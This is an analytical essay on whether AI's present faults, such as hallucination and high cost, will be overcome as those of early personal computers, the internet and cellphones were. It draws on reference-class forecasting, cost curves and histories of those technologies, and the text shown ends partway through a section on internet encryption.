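# Early computers, the internet and mobile phones as guides to the future of AI

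## The argument and how a reference class works

According to the early-shortcomings argument, the present faults of artificial intelligence (AI) are a poor guide to its future, because earlier technologies that succeeded also began with large faults. People who make this argument usually compare AI with the first personal computers, the early public internet and the first cellphones. The AI faults they have in mind are mostly those of language models, the systems trained to predict text that underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can be slow or costly to run, and they sometimes output false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination.

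Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a well-known version of the argument in February 2024, speaking by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, had remarked that nobody had yet seen world-changing applications and asked why OpenAI kept building larger models (ET Now, *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?*, 2024). Altman granted the point and compared current AI to "that very first cellphone with a black-and-white screen" (Taipei Times), which could do little besides make calls. Combs's *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (2024) gives a fuller quotation, in which Altman added that getting from that phone to the iPhone took "many decades". The headline of Business Insider's *Sam Altman compares today's ChatGPT to a 'barely useful cellphone'* (2024) comes from another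 line of the same answer.

Altman then forecast that AI would be much better in a few years and "pretty remarkable" in a decade. Language models have improved enough since 2022 that the first half has come true. But phones had needed several decades, and Altman allowed AI only one. The comparison therefore supports his prediction that AI would improve, but the pace he predicted needs a separate argument.

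### Two versions of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The first personal computers, the early public internet and the first cellphones had large faults.
2. People later overcame most of those faults.
3. AI has large faults now.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the respects that allowed people to overcome their faults.
5. Therefore people will probably overcome AI's faults.

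Line 5 is the predictive version. A weaker, defensive version does not require premise 4, because its conclusion is only that present faults do not show that AI will fail. Strictly, it requires only one of the three technologies, since a single counterexample refutes the rule that a technology with large early faults always fails.

A sensible critic thinks that large early faults make a technology more likely to fail. A counterexample doesn't refute that view; it refutes only the claim that such faults always lead to failure, which hardly anyone makes. To answer the critic, one would have to compare how often successful technologies had large early faults with how often failed ones did. If nearly every new technology is bad at first, whatever becomes of it later, the two rates are about equal and the faults are no evidence either way. The defensive version of the argument, that early faults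 don't predict failure, then holds, but the optimist can't treat those faults as a sign of success either.

The predictive version depends on premise 4. In Dubai, Altman supported it by saying that phones improved through a great deal of scaling of many kinds, and that OpenAI was scaling its models. A critic can reply with a disanalogy, a difference between the cases that weakens the inference from one to the other. How much a given disanalogy matters is hard to settle by trading examples, so forecasters have looked for a more disciplined method.

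### Forecasting from a reference class

The method goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have in *Intuitive Prediction*. For someone predicting a novel's sales, singular information covers its author, style and plot, and distributional information covers how novels sell in general. People rely on the first and neglect the second, even when the first is scanty and unreliable. Scientists and writers, for instance, keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite having missed many deadlines before.

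The cure is to start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps, which reduce to three:

1. Choose the class. It should be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough for its members to be comparable with the new case.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class, which means the spread as well as the average.
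3. Adjust for the case at hand, but only as far as one's knowledge of the case has predictive power.

Their own example shows the third step at work. An editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Shown two manuscripts, the editor could say which will sell better 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect foresight. The editor should keep only that fraction of the distance from the average:

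4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

When predictive power is zero, the forecast is the class average, however impressive the manuscript. So the less anyone can predict from the details of AI itself, the more the forecast depends on the choice of class.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, brought the method to large building projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the British Department for Transport adopted it in 2004. Of 172 completed road projects, about a fifth had overrun their budgets by more than 32%. A department willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun should therefore add 32% to its estimate, without having to guess what in particular will go wrong. A motorway estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £132 million.

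Flyvbjerg also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years. No one had mentioned the teams that gave up until somebody asked, and a list of the personal computer, the internet and the cellphone also leaves out the failures.

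### Why three cases are not a base rate

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weak. Kokotajlo doesn't object to analogies themselves, but complains that people give them the good reputation that reference classes earned on much better data.

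Three cases are weak evidence that a new technology will overcome its early faults. Even if only half of all new technologies did so, three drawn at random would all be successes one time in eight. These three also weren't drawn at random. People remember them because they succeeded, which is selection bias.

The three successes are also not independent, so to some extent they count as one. Computers, phones and the equipment that carries internet traffic all run on chips, and all benefited from Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

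CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, presents the average of three to five similar historical cases as the simplest baseline for a forecast, and suggests earlier technological revolutions as one source of cases. An average of so few cases seems reasonable as a first guess that the forecaster expects to revise, but it is much weaker support for telling a critic that history favors AI.

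### The reference class problem

Collecting more cases would help with sample size but make another difficulty plainer. In 1876 the English logician John Venn considered a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis and asked how likely he was to reach sixty-one. The man belongs to two groups with different survival rates, fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, which give different base rates.

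AI is an awkward case of it. Here are four places where a forecaster could file it:

- **Consumer electronics.** Devices such as calculators and digital cameras grew better and cheaper year after year. On this filing, most present complaints about AI will soon look quaint.
- **General-purpose technologies**, such as steam power and electricity, which spread through the whole economy. These succeeded, but the wait for the full benefits was long. The forecast is good for the technology and poor for anyone who needs results within five years.
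- **Software.** Programmers can change it quickly and never quite rid it of bugs, and it tends to arrive late and over budget. The guidance that Flyvbjerg reports would add 15% to 32% to the budget of a road, and anything from 10% to 200% to that of an IT project.
- **Past AI booms.** Funders lost patience in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when systems fell short of their builders' promises. This class predicts disappointment, followed by a long wait for the next attempt.

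Each of these classifications is reasonable, because language models run on chips, are software, have uses in most industries and come from a field with a history of booms.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, faced this problem when it estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. One input was the probability of success in the first year of trying. It set this by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Plausible changes to this input affected the final estimate more than changes to any other. Across the plausible settings, the chance of such AI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

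Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. The usual view was that it affected only the frequency definition. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for systems that make a great many predictions at once. The tools cannot remove it for an individual case such as the future of AI.

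Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, considered some forecasts essentially unique, such as the date of a cure for leukemia. Flyvbjerg warns that precedents are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. For example, one can compare the percentages by which two unrelated inventions overran their budgets, even though their costs may have nothing in common. Similarly, "will AI succeed?" has no obvious reference class, but one can ask of almost any technology how long a particular fault lasted and what removed it.

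### Which faults, and what "overcome" means

Asking about particular faults requires separating faults of degree from faults of kind. A fault of degree is too little of something the technology already provides, such as speed, memory or battery life. Examples are a phone whose battery lasts only half an hour of talk and a language model that costs too much per answer. A fault of kind is a failing in how the technology does its main job, and more of what it already provides may not fix it. Hallucination looks more like a fault of kind, because training on text teaches a model what people are likely to write, which is not always true.

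In Dubai, Altman came close to treating every fault of AI as a matter of degree. According to the ET Now transcript, he said the important thing about the next model was that it would be smarter, and that a slightly smarter general system is slightly better at everything. If he is right, hallucination should shrink along with AI's other faults, and the comparison with phones is a good one. But the history of longer battery life has little bearing on any faults that don't shrink as general ability increases.

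"Overcome" is just as slippery. It can mean any of four things:

- better performance, so that the technology does more, or does it faster;
- lower cost;
- higher reliability, so that it fails less often;
- wide use.

Any one of these four can improve without the others. A technology may reach a billion people with a fault still unfixed, because users have learned to live with it. Reliability is the hardest of the four to judge from averages. Suppose a model's error rate falls tenfold, from one answer in ten to one in a hundred. If a single error is serious and looks just like a correct answer, someone still has to check every answer.

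### A scholarly version: four phases

The most explicit academic statement of the analogy, *Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019), predates ChatGPT. It divides the histories of computing and the World Wide Web into four phases and predicts that AI will go through the same four.

| Phase | Computing | Web | AI (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | Open designs, such as the 1981 IBM PC | HTML, the common page format | AI systems that work together |
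| Usability | Graphical interfaces, such as the 1984 Macintosh | Style sheets, which separate content from layout | AI that non-experts can use |
| Consumerization | The iPhone (2007) and its app store | Social networks | AI that consumers build |
| Foundationalization | Cloud computing | The digital economy | An economy based on intelligence |

They placed the AI of 2019 at the very beginning, at the same stage as computing in the 1970s or the web in the early 1990s, when there were many separate successes that only experts could use or understand.

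The order of the phases has not held up well. Language models reached ordinary people through a plain chat box before the industry had common standards for connecting AI systems. A more serious limit is that the phases mostly describe how a technology spreads through homes, firms and institutions. A technology can pass through all four and keep serious faults, as Miikkulainen and colleagues observe of the web, where false news travels easily. They want AI's first phase to include standards of trust, ways of certifying that a system is fair, safe and aware of its own limits. But their histories of computing and the web contain no such step, so they offer no precedent for dealing with faults in the technology itself.

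### Rival methods

A forecaster can also make predictions without comparing AI to other technologies. One way is to extrapolate AI's own trends, such as the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010, according to CeSIA. Another is to ask how hard a task is and what it would take to build a machine that does it.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compares extrapolation with reasoning from difficulty. Extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks it cannot yet do, or does very badly, Erdil prefers to reason from difficulty, citing forecasts that went wrong. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules, and deep learning proved them wrong within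 a decade. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and question answering. AI gained all three through larger models and better algorithms. Anyone who had called those gaps faults of kind rather than degree in 2016 would have been mistaken, so the line between the two is easier to draw in hindsight.

Erdil's own estimate starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do whatever people can do. AI developers already have about as much computing power as a brain uses, and on most tasks as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find one lies somewhere between what the field has already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit based on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten equally likely.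 The total computation used should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the fifteen powers of ten and give a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but considers the result too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which nobody can check.

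This reasoning supports the defensive version of the early-shortcomings argument without relying on a comparison to earlier technologies. It also bears on the predictive version in a way that three success stories cannot. Careful people can often tell when they do not know something, so a machine that hallucinates less than today's models is possible. The brain provides no evidence about whether developers will achieve this by building larger versions of those models.

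## Personal computers: faults removed by better chips and new software

The first personal computer to sell well was the Altair 8800, which MITS, a small company in Albuquerque, brought out in January 1975. It was a $397 kit that buyers soldered together. According to the Computer History Museum's catalog entry, *Altair 8800 microcomputer*, it had 256 bytes of memory, enough to hold two or three sentences of text. It had no keyboard or screen, so owners entered programs by setting switches on the front panel and read the results from a row of lights.

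A useful Altair cost far more than the kit alone. By August 1975 MITS charged $439 for the kit. An owner who wanted to type programs in BASIC, a simple programming language, also had to buy a 4-kilobyte (KB) memory board for $264, an interface board for $124, the language for $60 and a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, for $1,500. With the kit, the total was almost $2,400, or about $14,000 in 2025 dollars. MITS had so much trouble with the memory board that one Altair owner started a company to sell a better one.

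Later machines came closer to being complete:

| Machine | Starting price | In 2025 dollars | Memory at that price | Storage | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altair 8800 (1975) | $397 | $2,400 | 256 bytes | None | Switches and lights |
| Apple II (1977) | $1,298 | $6,900 | 4 KB | Audio cassette | Keyboard, BASIC, a television as the screen |
| IBM PC (1981) | $1,565 | $5,500 | 16 KB | Audio cassette (floppy disk extra) | Keyboard, BASIC or typed commands |
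| Macintosh (1984) | $2,495 | $7,500 | 128 KB | 400 KB floppy disk | Mouse, windows and icons |

The Macintosh's starting price was six times the Altair's, but buyers got much more for their money. The Altair cost about $1,590 per kilobyte of memory and the Macintosh about $19.50, an eightyfold fall in nine years, and the Macintosh included a screen and a disk drive. The Macintosh's price and memory are from Low End Mac's *Apple Timeline, 1976-Present*.

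### What people thought home computers were for

Most early owners bought their machines for fun. BYTE magazine's first cover, in 1975, called computers "the world's greatest toy" (*The Hobby Computer Culture*, 2025). The following spring Bill Gates, whose new company sold BASIC for the Altair, warned that a computer without good software would end up "gathering dust in the closet". Grosch (1976) encouraged hobbyists to try text editing, art, music and games, but saw no point in using a computer for income tax or bank balances when a $15 calculator would do.

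Advertisers promised those household uses anyway, and owners who tried them were often disappointed. Time's 1970s article *Plugging In Everyman* quotes a Massachusetts man who had tried to balance his checkbook on a machine much like the Altair and found that doing it by hand was a lot faster.

In *What Good Are Home Computers?*, Lu (1982) went through the advertised uses one at a time. Balancing a checkbook took the same keystrokes on a $1,000 computer as on a $7 calculator. A box of cards was a cheaper and quicker place to keep recipes. A tax program might contain mistakes, so a careful person would have to check it by doing the taxes by hand, and do so again every year when the law changed. Receiving one day's newspaper over the telephone took about seven hours and cost $35. Lu nonetheless wrote the article on a computer and recommended computers to people who did research or writing at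 home.

Surveys mostly support Lu's account. Baer's *Information Technologies in the Home* reports a 1983 survey in which 53% of people interested in getting a computer named home budgeting as a use, compared with 27% of those who had bought one. Games were named by 21% of the interested group and 41% of the buyers. Time's *The Computer Moves In*, from January 1983, mentions estimates that more than half of personal computers bought for the home were mainly for games. By the summer of 1984, the home-computing magazine Compute! was describing a mild consumer backlash caused by customers having "no idea what to do with the computers" once they got them home.

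Sales to homes fell that year as well, from 5.1 million to an estimated 4.6 million, according to Baer's figures. But the whole decline was in the cheapest machines, which dropped from 3.5 million to 0.7 million, while sales of the most capable ones tripled. So the backlash seems to have been against bad computers more than against computers in general. The columnist David Thornburg came close to saying this at the time. After making fun of using computers for Christmas card lists, recipes and checkbooks, he argued that the true home computer market did not yet exist.

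### What removed each fault

Lu's complaints were all fair in 1982, but they had different remedies. Seven hours to receive a 130,000-word newspaper works out at about 30 characters a second. That was too slow, and faster connections fixed it. A faster computer would not have helped with the checkbook, because the owner still had to type in every check. That problem went away when banks put their records online. The trouble with tax programs eased once companies revised them every year and sold them to so many people that customers found and reported the mistakes.

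The larger faults of the early machines show the same mixture of causes.

Memory and speed improved almost entirely because of better chips. In 1977 an Apple II with 48 KB of memory cost $2,638, twice the price of the basic machine. Memory prices then fell so quickly that Apple soon made 48 KB standard on the next model, the Apple II Plus of 1979.

**Storage.** Cassettes were slow and unreliable. Floppy disks, which IBM had introduced in 1971, solved these problems, and Apple began selling a drive for the Apple II in 1978 for $495. Mass production made drives cheap enough to replace cassettes in American homes after about 1984. Disks store data magnetically, so this improvement depended little on the number of transistors on a chip.

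Cheaper chips and competition lowered the price of personal computers. IBM had used an open design that other manufacturers could copy, and by the end of the 1980s copies of its improved model, the PC XT, sold for less than $1,000.

**Lack of software.** VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, did the most to change this after its release in October 1979. Each cell in its grid could hold a number or a formula that referred to other cells. When the user changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it. A manager could now see at once how a price rise would affect a year's profit, which had taken hours to work out with a pencil and a calculator. Apple II sales rose from 35,000 in 1979 to 78,000 in 1980, according to course slides from Columbia University (2011). VisiCalc accounts for only part of that increase, because the disk drive and the Apple II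 Plus were also new and the whole market was growing.

**Difficulty of use.** Graphical interfaces made computers easier to use by letting people point at pictures on the screen instead of typing commands. Researchers at Xerox had one working in 1973. Apple's first computer with a mouse, the Lisa, cost $9,995 in January 1983, according to Low End Mac's *Apple Timeline, 1981-85*. The Macintosh cost $2,495 a year later, but its 128 KB of memory was barely enough, and after eight months Apple added a 512 KB model for $3,195. Most people used graphical interfaces only after they came to IBM-compatible computers, around 1990.

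Moore's law mattered much more for the graphical interface than for the spreadsheet. VisiCalc ran on the same 1 MHz processor that Apple had been selling since 1977. It needed more memory than the cheapest Apple II had, but otherwise the hardware was ready before anyone thought of the program. The graphical interface was invented a decade before ordinary buyers could afford chips capable of running it. Someone who had visited Xerox and extrapolated chip prices in 1975 could have predicted cheap graphical computers reasonably well, but would have had no way to predict the spreadsheet.

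Crashes and poor security lasted much longer. A program on an early home computer usually had full control of the machine, so a mistake in it could stop everything. Unix, an operating system for larger computers, already addressed this in the 1970s by keeping programs and users separate. Lighterra's *The History of Computers* estimates that these features took another fifteen years to reach personal computers and more than twenty to reach the mainstream IBM PC. They were delayed at first because cheap processors lacked the necessary circuits, and later because customers wanted their old programs to keep running.

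Better chips even made part of this problem worse. The operating system of an early home computer fitted into a few kilobytes, which left little room for bugs. Cheap memory allowed programmers to write much larger systems with many more mistakes in them. Crashes eventually became rare, but security flaws remain, and software companies still release fixes for them every month, half a century after the Altair.

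### Moore's law and Wright's law

The eightyfold fall in price per kilobyte is an example of a pattern that economists have studied in many technologies. Moore's law in its original form is about the number of transistors on a chip. The general form says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed share each year:

cost after t years = C × 2^(−t/h),

where C is the cost today and h is the number of years it takes to halve. If a component costs $100 and its cost halves every two years, it will cost $100 × 2^(−5), or about $3, in ten years.

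Wright's law is older. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making an airplane depended on how many the industry had already built. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) states the law for any measure of performance. For cost it becomes

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units ever made and B and w are constants for that technology. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32 that is 0.8, so a product that costs $100 when the industry has made a thousand will cost $80 at two thousand, $64 at four thousand and $51 at eight thousand. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

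If production stopped, cost would keep falling under Moore's law but stay the same under Wright's law. In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart, because production tends to grow exponentially. For example, if total output doubles every year and cost halves every two years, both laws hold, with w = 0.5 in Wright's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well such curves forecast in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted six laws to the data up to some past year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Computers followed the same kind of curve as the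 other technologies, but a steeper one. The price of milk also falls roughly exponentially, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) puts the rate at only about 2% a year.

The forecasts were useful but far from exact. Using solar power data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from a home system would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) explain why the range widens. They treat cost as a random walk with a downward drift, so each year's surprise carries over into all later years. When tested on 53 technologies, this model described the size of the forecasting errors quite well.

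There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to AI. The first is selection bias again, because the database of Nagy and colleagues includes only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which leaves out anything that failed in its first few years. The second is that they measured only unit cost. Their curves are evidence that people usually overcome one fault of degree, high cost, in technologies that survive, but the curves don't show whether a technology will start doing its main job properly.

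Experts can also be too pessimistic about such curves. In Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, Gordon Bell, who led research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, recalls predicting in 1972 that chips would improve for another six years and then level off. He explains that engineers can see two product generations ahead, which then meant six years, and mistake the limit of their view for the limit of the technology. He also points out that Moore's law describes the collective behavior of everyone in the chip industry, not a law of nature. It held because companies kept paying for the next generation of chips.

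### Does AI have a comparable driver?

AI developers benefit from both better chips and better algorithms. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, describes how the two interact. Faster chips allow researchers to train larger neural networks on more data, and better software allows them to divide the work among many chips. Faster chips also let researchers run more experiments in a given time, which gives them more chances to find a better algorithm. Brundage cites an earlier study of several areas of computing, in which algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as hardware.

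Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has since estimated each part. In 2022 it estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips, the kind used for AI, doubles about every two and a half years. This is growth by a factor of 1.3 a year, a little slower than Moore's law. In 2024 it estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is five to fourteen months.

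The computing power used in training has grown faster than either, by a factor of about 4.2 a year, according to CeSIA. Better chips at a constant budget would account for a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of about three must have come from buying more chips, running them for longer and using them more efficiently, and most of this costs money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

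A serious objection to comparing AI with personal computers is that each generation of chips gave people the same computing for less money, while each generation of AI has cost more to train than the one before. On this view, AI is following something like the reverse of Moore's law.

The objection compares two different quantities, though. The cost that fell for chips was that of a fixed amount of computing, so the comparable figure for AI is the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. Multiplying Epoch AI's two factors, 1.3 and 2.8, suggests that this cost falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year. A model that costs $10 million to train now would cost $2.7 million in a year and about $700,000 in two. Chipmakers have also had to spend more on every generation, and a leading chip factory now costs tens of billions of dollars. Computer buyers never noticed, because manufacturers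 spread the expense over a huge number of chips. AI companies can spread the cost of training over their users in the same way, and the prices they charge are a separate matter from that cost.

This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. If today's best models still have a fault, cheaper copies of them will have it too, and removing it may require a better model than anyone has yet trained. The relevant cost is then that of training frontier models. Growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies a budget by about 80 in five years, which no industry can keep up for long. By comparison, the Macintosh was a great advance on the Altair at about three times the inflation-adjusted price. When AI budgets stop growing, progress will have to come from chips and algorithms alone. Together, these would still bring faster progress than anything the personal computer had, provided algorithms keep improving at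 their recent rate. That is much less certain than the progress of chips was, because each new algorithm has to be invented, as the spreadsheet was.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate defines performance as how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better have also been better at many tasks, but they can still hallucinate.

### Exact machines and probabilistic ones

Early computers and language models differ most in how reliably they perform their main function. An Altair was slow and could do very little, but it added numbers correctly. A patient user with a suitable task could therefore rely on it. A language model gives fluent answers on almost any subject in seconds, but some are wrong, so producing them faster only gives the user more to check.

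Mistakes in ordinary software are also easier to repair than mistakes in a language model. The tax programs that worried Lu contained errors, but the same program given the same figures makes the same error every time, and a programmer who finds the faulty line can correct it for every customer at once. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there is usually no faulty line to correct. A model that answers a question correctly may also get it wrong when the wording changes.

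One answer is that exact computers are themselves made of inexact parts. The voltages inside a chip vary, and a circuit treats anything above a threshold as 1 and anything below another as 0, which removes small errors before they can add up. Engineers handle larger errors by adding redundancy. Suppose a noisy line flips one bit in a hundred. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip. With an error rate of p, the chance of that is

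3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which for p = 0.01 is about 0.0003, or one in 3,400. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a more economical method in 1950. It adds three check bits to every four bits of data, arranged so that the pattern of failed checks identifies whichever single bit has flipped. A few years later John von Neumann showed that, with enough copies and majority votes, one can build a reliable computer from unreliable components.

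So a system can be very reliable even if its parts sometimes err. AI developers already use this idea when they have a model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. But the arithmetic above assumes that the copies fail independently, and a model that has learned a common misconception will tend to repeat it. Suppose each copy gets one answer in a hundred wrong, and a tenth of those mistakes are shared by every copy. The majority of three will then be wrong about once in 800 answers, and adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below one in 1,000. The larger the share of mistakes the copies have in common, the less voting helps.

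Checking against something outside the system avoids this difficulty. Home computer owners in the early 1980s often typed in programs printed in magazines, and a single wrong character could ruin hours of work. In October 1983 one publisher introduced the Automatic Proofreader, a short program that calculated a number from each line as the owner typed it. If that number differed from the one printed beside the line, the owner had mistyped something. Typists became no more accurate, but far fewer of their errors went unnoticed. The check worked because the magazine had calculated its numbers from a correct copy.

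Language models can have an equivalent of error-correcting codes wherever a correct answer is easy to recognize. Software can test the code a model writes, redo its arithmetic or verify each step of a formal proof. For those tasks the history of computing is encouraging, and the model's error rate matters less than the quality of the check. Software can't check a summary of a long meeting or advice about whether to accept a job in the same way, because there is no correct version to compare it with. Error-correcting codes are no precedent for such tasks, where the model itself has to improve.

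Speech recognition is a better comparison. Like a language model, a program that turns speech into text has to make a best guess, and for decades the guesses were poor. Bell describes the early forecasts in Denning's collection. In 1960, after a year of work on computerized speech, he was sure that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. In 1962 the head of RCA's laboratories described a machine that would type what it heard, another that would translate the text and a third that would read the translation aloud. Chips improved year after year while these predictions kept failing, and by the late 1990s Bell had decided that it was a 40-year problem. Researchers needed more computing power, but also statistical methods and very large collections of recorded speech. Phones now do all three jobs, though they still sometimes mishear people.

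## The public internet: slow, insecure and doubted, but cheap from the start

Better chips did much less for the early internet than for the personal computer, because most of the internet's faults came from the phone lines, the software and the conduct of other users. According to Quartz, about 14 million people used the internet in 1993, most of them at universities and research institutions. The World Wide Web, the linked pages that most people now call "the internet", was still tiny. Matthew Gray, an MIT student, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later.

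People at home connected through a modem, which converted data into sounds that an ordinary phone line could carry. A good modem in 1995 received 28,800 bits a second. A four-minute song in MP3, the compressed format that became popular a few years later, usually takes 128,000 bits for each second of music:

128,000 × 240 = 30.7 million bits.

Downloading a compressed song took about 18 minutes, and picking up a phone in the house could interrupt it. The same song at CD quality is eleven times as large and took more than three hours. AOL, one of the biggest American providers, charged $2.95 an hour after the first five hours each month, so the connection time for the compressed song could cost almost 90 cents. On a 100-megabit connection today, the compressed song downloads in a third of a second.

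### Stoll's complaints

In February 1995 Newsweek published an essay by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had once tracked down a hacker working for the KGB. Stoll argued that promoters were overselling the internet, and supported this with examples of problems people had using it. He didn't predict that the internet would fail, though people often cite the essay as if he did. Nor did he claim that hardware and software would stop improving in the mid-1990s, as the introduction to The Hustle's reprint, *Newsweek in 1995*, says he did.

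One of these was an attempt to find the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. The search returned hundreds of files, and Stoll spent 15 minutes on a biography by an eighth grader, a computer game that didn't work and a picture of a London monument. None gave the date, which was 1805. Messages saying that too many people were connected kept interrupting the search.

With three decades of hindsight, the complaints sort roughly as follows:

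| | Stoll's complaint in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Searching takes too long and finds junk | Better ranking of results |
| Fixed | The network turns users away when busy | More capacity |
| Fixed | Nobody can send money safely | Encryption, and card companies that cover losses |
| Fixed | Reading on a screen is a chore, and a laptop is no use on the beach | E-readers, tablets and phones |
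| Not fixed | With no editors, users can't tell what is worth reading | Search engines hide much of the junk, but false material still spreads |
| Not fixed | Online discussion brings harassment and anonymous threats | Moderators remove some of it |
| Right | Software can't replace a competent teacher | Pupils fell behind when schools went online in 2020 |
| Right | Online chat is a poor substitute for meeting friends | Most people would still agree |

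Stoll also thought online shops would fail for lack of salespeople. Nobody fixed that one, because shoppers turned out not to miss them.

Almost everything in the table fairly described the internet in 1995, but Stoll wrongly inferred from it that people would not buy books, newspapers or airline tickets online. Quartz notes that Stoll was right that the internet was full of unreliable information, but that it succeeded even though this problem remained. That supports the defensive version of the early-shortcomings argument but not the predictive one.

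Stoll's book of the same year, *Silicon Snake Oil*, was too optimistic about privacy. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) quotes a passage in which Stoll expects privacy to survive because finding out about people is expensive. It became cheap, and tracking people online became the basis of a large advertising industry. Stoll treated the technology of 1995 as fixed, so he missed this new harm as well as several fixes for the internet's flaws.

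### Metcalfe's collapse

Robert Metcalfe had even better credentials because he had invented Ethernet, the standard way to wire computers into a local network. He predicted in the trade magazine InfoWorld on December 4, 1995, that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University keeps the column in a database of early predictions about the internet.

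Metcalfe gave eleven reasons. On capacity, in an argument also in the Elon University database, he said that the network coped badly with overloads and that the O. J. Simpson verdict alone had choked it that October. Customers paid a flat monthly fee however much they used, so growth brought providers more traffic without enough money to carry it. He also expected investors to stop covering the losses.

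The internet had large failures in 1996. According to Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words*, Metcalfe told a conference in April 1997 that users had lost anywhere from thousands to millions of hours of service in outages at AOL and two other providers. But he admitted that the great collapse had not come. He had promised to eat the column if he was wrong, so he blended it with some liquid and drank it. The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) reports that he later called this his best publicity stunt.

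A collapse of the kind he feared had already happened on a small scale. In October 1986 the connection between two sites in Berkeley slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending lost data immediately, which added to the congestion and caused more losses. Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the sites, devised a fix in which each computer cuts its sending rate sharply when data goes missing, then raises it gradually. Most of the internet had adopted these rules by 1995, so overloads usually slowed it instead of stopping it.

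Metcalfe's point about money was reasonable, but it proved wrong because investors went on to pay for far more capacity than anyone could use, which few people would have guessed.

### What fixed payment, search and speed

**Payment.** The mathematics for sending a card number safely was almost twenty years old when Stoll complained. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a code with two keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. Here is a toy version. A shop multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, together with the exponent 3. It keeps another exponent, 7, secret. To send the number 4, a customer computes

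4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33,

and sends 31. The shop computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who knows 31, 33 and 3 still needs the secret exponent, and the obvious way to find it is to split 33 into its two primes. This is easy for 33 but was out of reach for the numbers with hundreds of digits that shops came to use.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, built this kind of encryption into its software in early 1995. That September two Berkeley students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed they could break it within minutes, because the browser generated its secret numbers partly from the time of day. Netscape quickly fixed the flaw.

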